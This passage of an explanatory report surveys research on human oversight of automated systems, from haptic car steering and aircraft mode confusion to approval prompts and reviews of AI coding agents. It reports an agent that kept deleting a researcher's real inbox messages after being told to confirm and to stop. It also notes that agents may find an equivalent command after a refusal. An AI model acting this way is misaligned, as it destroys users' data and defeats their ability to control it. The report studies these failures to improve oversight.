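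Javdani and colleagues compared this method with blending in a study of ten people with experience in robotics. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system. People finished significantly faster with the new method (*p* = 0.006) and gave less input (*p* = 0.021).

Participants tended to feel more in control with blending than with the new method. They rated their wish to use blending at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the new method. On another scale, from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), the average was 2.9. Neither preference was statistically significant in such a small group, but the researchers had expected the new method to be more popular because it was faster. One participant was a little faster with the new method but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

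The speed gain may come partly from giving more help. The blending system based its confidence on distance, so it gave no help at the starting position, while the other system helped immediately. A blending system that based its confidence on goal probabilities might have narrowed the gap.

People also used the new method in different ways. Some who preferred it let the robot move mostly on its own and pushed only to steer it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests it was taking a route they would not have chosen. Nobody had told them how either system worked, and one participant came to slightly prefer the new method after learning how it behaved. Javdani and colleagues suggest that more training or an explanation might have changed people's preferences, but they didn't test either.

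### Haptic shared control

With a joystick, the user sees the robot's contribution only after the robot has moved. Haptic shared control, which David Abbink and colleagues have promoted for cars, lets her feel it in her hands. A motor turns the same steering wheel that the driver is holding, with a force such as:

torque = *K* × (system's steering angle − actual steering angle)

Suppose *K* is 0.3 newton metres per degree, and the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees to the left to pass a cyclist while the system's steering angle is 0 degrees, or straight ahead. She feels a pull of 3 newton metres to the right, but the car still goes where she steers. If she loosens her grip, the wheel turns back. *K* affects how control is divided, as α does in blending, but so does the strength of her grip, which she can change instantly without adjusting a setting.

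Opposite forces can still cancel out in front of an obstacle, but the driver feels the conflict as it begins and can push harder. With blending, the car's front wheels may not follow the way she has turned the steering wheel, and she may not know why.

Driving-simulator experiments have found clear short-term benefits. Griffiths and Gillespie reported in 2005 that force applied to the steering wheel by an assistance system improved lane-keeping by at least 30 per cent and reduced drivers' need to look at the road by 29 per cent. Needing to look at the road less is a benefit only if drivers use the spare attention well. In a 2012 review, Abbink and colleagues found plenty of evidence for better control with less effort, but little on how months of use affect drivers' trust, over-reliance and skill.

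The force is a very limited form of exposed reasoning. It shows which way the system is steering and how strongly, but not why. A pull to the right might mean that the car's sensors have detected a lorry on the left, or that the software has mistaken a repair in the road surface for a lane marking.

### What the machine should show

People who supervise several vehicles can't feel each one through a wheel and depend on a screen. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues, working for the US Army, proposed a model of what that screen should contain, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It has three levels, based on an established account of how people perceive a situation, understand it and anticipate what comes next:

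1. what the machine is doing and plans to do
2. why, including the constraints it has considered
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is

For example, a drone's display might show its route to a harbour, then the reason (it is the nearest drone with a night camera), then the forecast (it will arrive in 12 minutes, with a 70 per cent chance of finding the boat still there). These levels describe only what the operator can see and, unlike the levels of automation, do not change how the work is divided.

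Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended two plans and ranked them. Participants did eight missions with each of three displays, and each display showed one more level of the model than the last. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

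As the display showed more of the machine's reasoning, participants accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones, and their trust also rose. They took no longer to respond and did not report a heavier workload. This is some of the better evidence for showing a machine's reasoning, because it suggests that participants became better at judging recommendations, not just more willing to accept them.

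Displayed reasoning had the opposite effect in the hiring experiment, perhaps because participants there read only an argument for the recommendation. The vehicle display showed the agent's uncertainty and the constraints it had considered, so an operator could notice if the commander's latest message was not among them.

A simpler approach is to tell people in advance where the machine fails. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants controlled a changing process with the same AI support, but only some received instructions describing a specific weakness of the AI. Those participants performed better, particularly when the AI made a mistake. After working with the AI, the two groups did not differ in how much they trusted it.

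A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have missed the benefit. However, the instructions described the machine's limits, not its reasoning about the specific case. The designer must also know the weakness beforehand and describe it so that operators can recognise it while they are busy.

Telling people about an AI's weaknesses has had mixed results in tasks without time pressure. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, found that an AI's account of its strengths and weaknesses helped people match their trust to its performance when they predicted incomes. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) had people examine an AI system for faults but did not find the expected improvement in reliance. It warns that evidence of weaknesses can lead people to underestimate the system and reject good advice. Knowing that a machine is weak in a recognisable situation gives an operator a reason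 to intervene there and leave it alone elsewhere, whereas a general impression that it makes mistakes does not.

### Mode confusion in aircraft

An autopilot has several modes, and the same control can have a different effect in each. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode while it is in another. The pilot then gives a command that suits the assumed mode instead of the actual one.

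In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain as it approached Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but one of the most likely explanations was that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and had left the autopilot in vertical-speed mode. The same knob set both the angle and the vertical speed, and in vertical-speed mode a setting of 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as the crew intended.

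The display was accurate throughout. It showed "−3.3" for the angle and "−33" for the vertical speed, along with the name of the mode. A busy crew could easily have mistaken one for the other. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with all four digits, so the two settings no longer looked alike.

If this crew did confuse the modes, they needed to notice that the autopilot was following a different instruction from the one they thought they had given. This belongs to the first and simplest level of the transparency model, which covers what the machine is doing now. An explanation of how the autopilot calculated its descent would hardly have helped them.

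### Taking over an automated car

Some automated cars drive themselves in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and alert the driver to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. This is a form of traded control in which the driver has limited time to respond. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of such takeovers and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels about 90 metres.

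Drivers can also take the controls before they understand the traffic. A driver who looks up from her phone may grab the wheel within a second or two and still not know that a motorcycle is beside her. The average also includes urgent situations, in which people respond faster. People in a simulator may also expect a request sooner than someone an hour into a commute.

Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis pooled 51 experiments on drivers taking over from automated cars. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing something else, especially if it used the same senses or hands as driving. There was weak evidence that less warning made takeovers worse. Giving drivers information to support them during the takeover had no detectable effect, at least in the forms researchers had tried. Once the car signals for a takeover, the driver has a few seconds to look at the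 road, and looking at a screen takes up some of that time.

A driver might respond better to a request to take over if she could anticipate it, but machine failures are hard to foresee. Kandul et al. (2023) asked people to predict whether spacecraft landings in a computer game would succeed. Participants were less accurate when an AI was flying than when a person was. A passenger can often tell that a human driver is struggling because the car wobbles or slows. But an automated car may hold its lane perfectly until it reaches a situation it can't handle, so the driver has no reason to look up before then.

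## Approving and interrupting AI agents

An automated car keeps moving while its driver works out what is happening, but an AI agent can stop and wait. A coding agent can ask before it deletes a folder, and the user can take an hour to answer. The fifth premise of the argument for showing reasoning is that the division of control leaves the user time and authority to act. This premise ought to hold more easily for agents than for cars.

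However, agents can ask users for many decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each instruction led to about 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, though some led to more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, so a user who checked every action would make about 40 decisions.

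Agents also work alone for longer than they used to. In Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn (the work between one stop and the next) lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### What each kind of supervision gives the user

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described setting limits for an agent beforehand, planning with it, monitoring it as it worked and reviewing the result. Many agents also ask for approval before individual actions. These methods give the user different information and amounts of time.

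| | What the user sees | Time to decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or change | Unlimited, because the agent waits | Its purpose or effect may be unclear |
| Approving a plan | All the intended steps | Unlimited, because work hasn't begun | The plan may not cover what the agent finds later |
| Watching and interrupting | Actions as they happen | Often seconds | The harm may come before the user reacts |
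| Reviewing finished work | The result, perhaps with a record of the steps | Unlimited | Some harm may be permanent |

An approval prompt often shows a command without showing what it will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show the command's effect on the files (some reports involved both). A prompt that read "this will delete 214 files, 12 of which have no backup" would take no longer to read and would show the user what they were approving.

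A plan gives the purpose of each step, and some systems let the user edit it. But the user approves the plan before the agent has opened most of the files, so a step that sounds harmless may not be. For example, when carrying out the step "Tidy the project folder", the agent may treat the user's only copy of some data as clutter and delete it.

Users can also have less control over an agent than they appear to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only more text in the model's input. Reliably preventing an action requires software that blocks it whatever the model generates.

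In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. They recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another command with the same effect.

### From operator to observer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role they give the user:

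| Level | User's role | What the user does and controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads, and may pause it but not take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants consent to a consequential action |
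| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can use only an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple task. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, their scale describes what the user does throughout a task, including any planning.

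The approver has a formal veto but has taken little part in the work. A collaborator who helped choose the data for a report can judge whether the agent needs another database, whereas an approver who returns after 40 minutes may see only a request for a password. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at the approver level.

### How people answer approval prompts

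People seem to put more effort into an AI agent's plan than into its individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of prompts for individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Similarly, in the company's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

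Neither percentage measures how carefully people checked what they were shown. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve those 97. A user may also reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach. That is a good reason to show her the plan, but her rejection doesn't mean she would notice a dangerous step in it.

A test with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

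Anthropic published these figures to defend a change to its product, and automatic checks have since replaced most approval prompts by default. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and a developer who risked losing a week's work might be more careful.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent suggests fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report randomising the position of the dangerous prompt, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

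Approval prompts worked much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required. These rates give a discrimination score (*d′*) of about 1.8, which means participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well.

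Some of the participants' apparent mistakes were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68 per cent of the unrequested actions.

The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. Unrequested actions were common in that study, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among perhaps dozens of ordinary ones. Any of these differences could help explain the gap between 59.6 and 13.6 per cent. An experiment that varied them separately would be useful to designers.

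Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions in Yan's experiment, as they should have if fatigue were the main problem. Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that came up. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already done the checking. But Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, so they may already have differed from the others.

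### Careful people who approve without looking

Many developers who say they review an agent's code carefully still often approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, the figure was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

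Reviewing an agent's code can't replace reviewing its actions, because an agent may read a file of passwords or delete a database while producing code that looks good. Yet only 20 per cent of respondents said they kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve. The survey relied on people's own reports of their habits and can't show what caused them.

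Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check. The link may also arise because developers who like detail tend both to inspect changes and to reject risky actions.

Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off all approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of sessions began with prompts turned off. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A user who clicks "don't ask again" to finish a small job may not want to give the same permission next month, when the agent has access to customers' data.

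### What research on vigilance predicts

Psychologists have studied how people watch for rare events since the Second World War, when radar operators missed faint signals. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and pressed a key when it made a double jump. They caught roughly 85 per cent of these double jumps in the first half-hour and 75 per cent in the second.

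Anthropic's testers had a different task from Mackworth's subjects, although their decline looks similar. A double jump was over in a moment, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. The testers approved the dangerous command while it was in front of them. Their decline is closer to habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Mackworth's results apply more directly to someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past.

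Multitasking makes monitoring harder. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system watched the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Developers often do something else while an agent runs, and they have little reason to check on an agent that is consistently good.

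People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. This may be one reason Yan's participants, for whom 7 of 18 actions were unrequested, did much better than Anthropic's testers.

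### Better-aimed supervision or complacency

People who stop approving individual actions can still watch and interrupt. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose too, from about 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

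Anthropic thinks users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users spend less time on harmless actions and save their attention for the ones that matter.

The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Whether that is too many depends on how often the agent goes wrong. The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it seems, because a user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one, but has to interrupt it once she turns the approval prompts off.

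Suppose a new user interrupts an agent in 5 per cent of turns and refuses an action in another 6 per cent, so she corrects it in 11 per cent of turns. With experience, she turns off the approval prompts and interrupts 9 per cent of turns. She now interrupts nearly twice as often but corrects the agent less often overall.

Many interruptions are also unrelated to danger. In 32 per cent of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to add missing technical context or correct something, and in 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the shares are approximate.

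Researchers would need to know which turns contained a mistake to tell the two readings apart. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 turns out of 100 and an experienced user interrupts 9. She is supervising well if 8 of her interruptions fall on the bad turns, but if only 1 does, she is doing about as well as someone who picks turns at random. Researchers would also need to record whether users stopped the agent before or after the harm, and follow the same people over time. The accounts in Anthropic's comparison were at most five months old, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and was hardly a typical user to begin with.

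Other studies found little evidence that using agents makes people better at supervising them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review, and didn't use more safeguards to compensate. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on finished code, found no link between experience with agents and fixing hidden defects. Skill in the programming language did help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though only 36 people took part.

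Knowledge of the task also seems to help when an agent runs into trouble. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, Claude rated each user's apparent expertise in the subject. Among sessions that showed clear signs of failure along the way, 15 per cent of those run by experts ended in success that was verifiable from the record, compared with 4 per cent of those run by novices. Companies should therefore probably choose people who understand the work to supervise agents, even if they have less experience with the agent.

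Agents take on some of the supervision by asking questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions save the user from watching constantly, but they help only with problems the agent detects, and it won't ask about a mistaken assumption it treats as certain.

### Reviewing the finished work

Someone who reviews an agent's work at the end has plenty of time and, in principle, access to the whole record. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well this kind of review works by giving each participant six small programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the supplied automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

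Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time would have gone on the repair itself, but the difference also suggests that people caught more defects when they looked for longer.

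The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round of tasks to 51 per cent in the second. Participants saw their results between rounds, so feedback may have caused the improvement, though they had also had more practice.

An obvious failure may make people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as a sign that vigilance fades, but the numbers are small. Overall, participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

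A clearer record of the agent's steps doesn't solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) began with Magentic-UI, which lets users edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve actions that are hard to reverse. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Even with these controls, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. Participants were running three tasks at once, as many people would with a slow agent.

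The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant step. Twelve people judged some finished answers using this display and other answers using the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
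| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster, but accuracy hardly changed, and those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements misled people. If the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as complete, the display ticked it too, so the ticks were a poor guide to where those mistakes were. The study had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

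### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

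- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover much of the fifth premise, although Article 14 doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have.

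Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Article 14 will usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that writes ordinary software.

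Approval prompts could meet part of the requirement, because they let people refuse an action. A working stop button also lets them halt the system. Neither helps them understand the system's limits or interpret its output, and a long series of prompts may encourage the automation bias that Article 14 mentions. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch, but a provider that relied on prompts alone would have to explain why it considered the oversight effective. A result like 13.6 per cent would make that very difficult.

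Article 14 also does not require someone to approve every action. Anthropic opposes such a requirement, arguing that it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but the evidence on approval prompts mostly supports it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) treats a wider set of interface features as ways of governing agents, including controls for interrupting an agent and editing its plan.

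A recruiter using an agent that ranks job applicants could approve the criteria at the start, review the original applications of a sample of rejected candidates, and reverse any rejection before the letters go out. The provider could test this arrangement by planting some wrongly rejected candidates and counting how many the recruiter finds.
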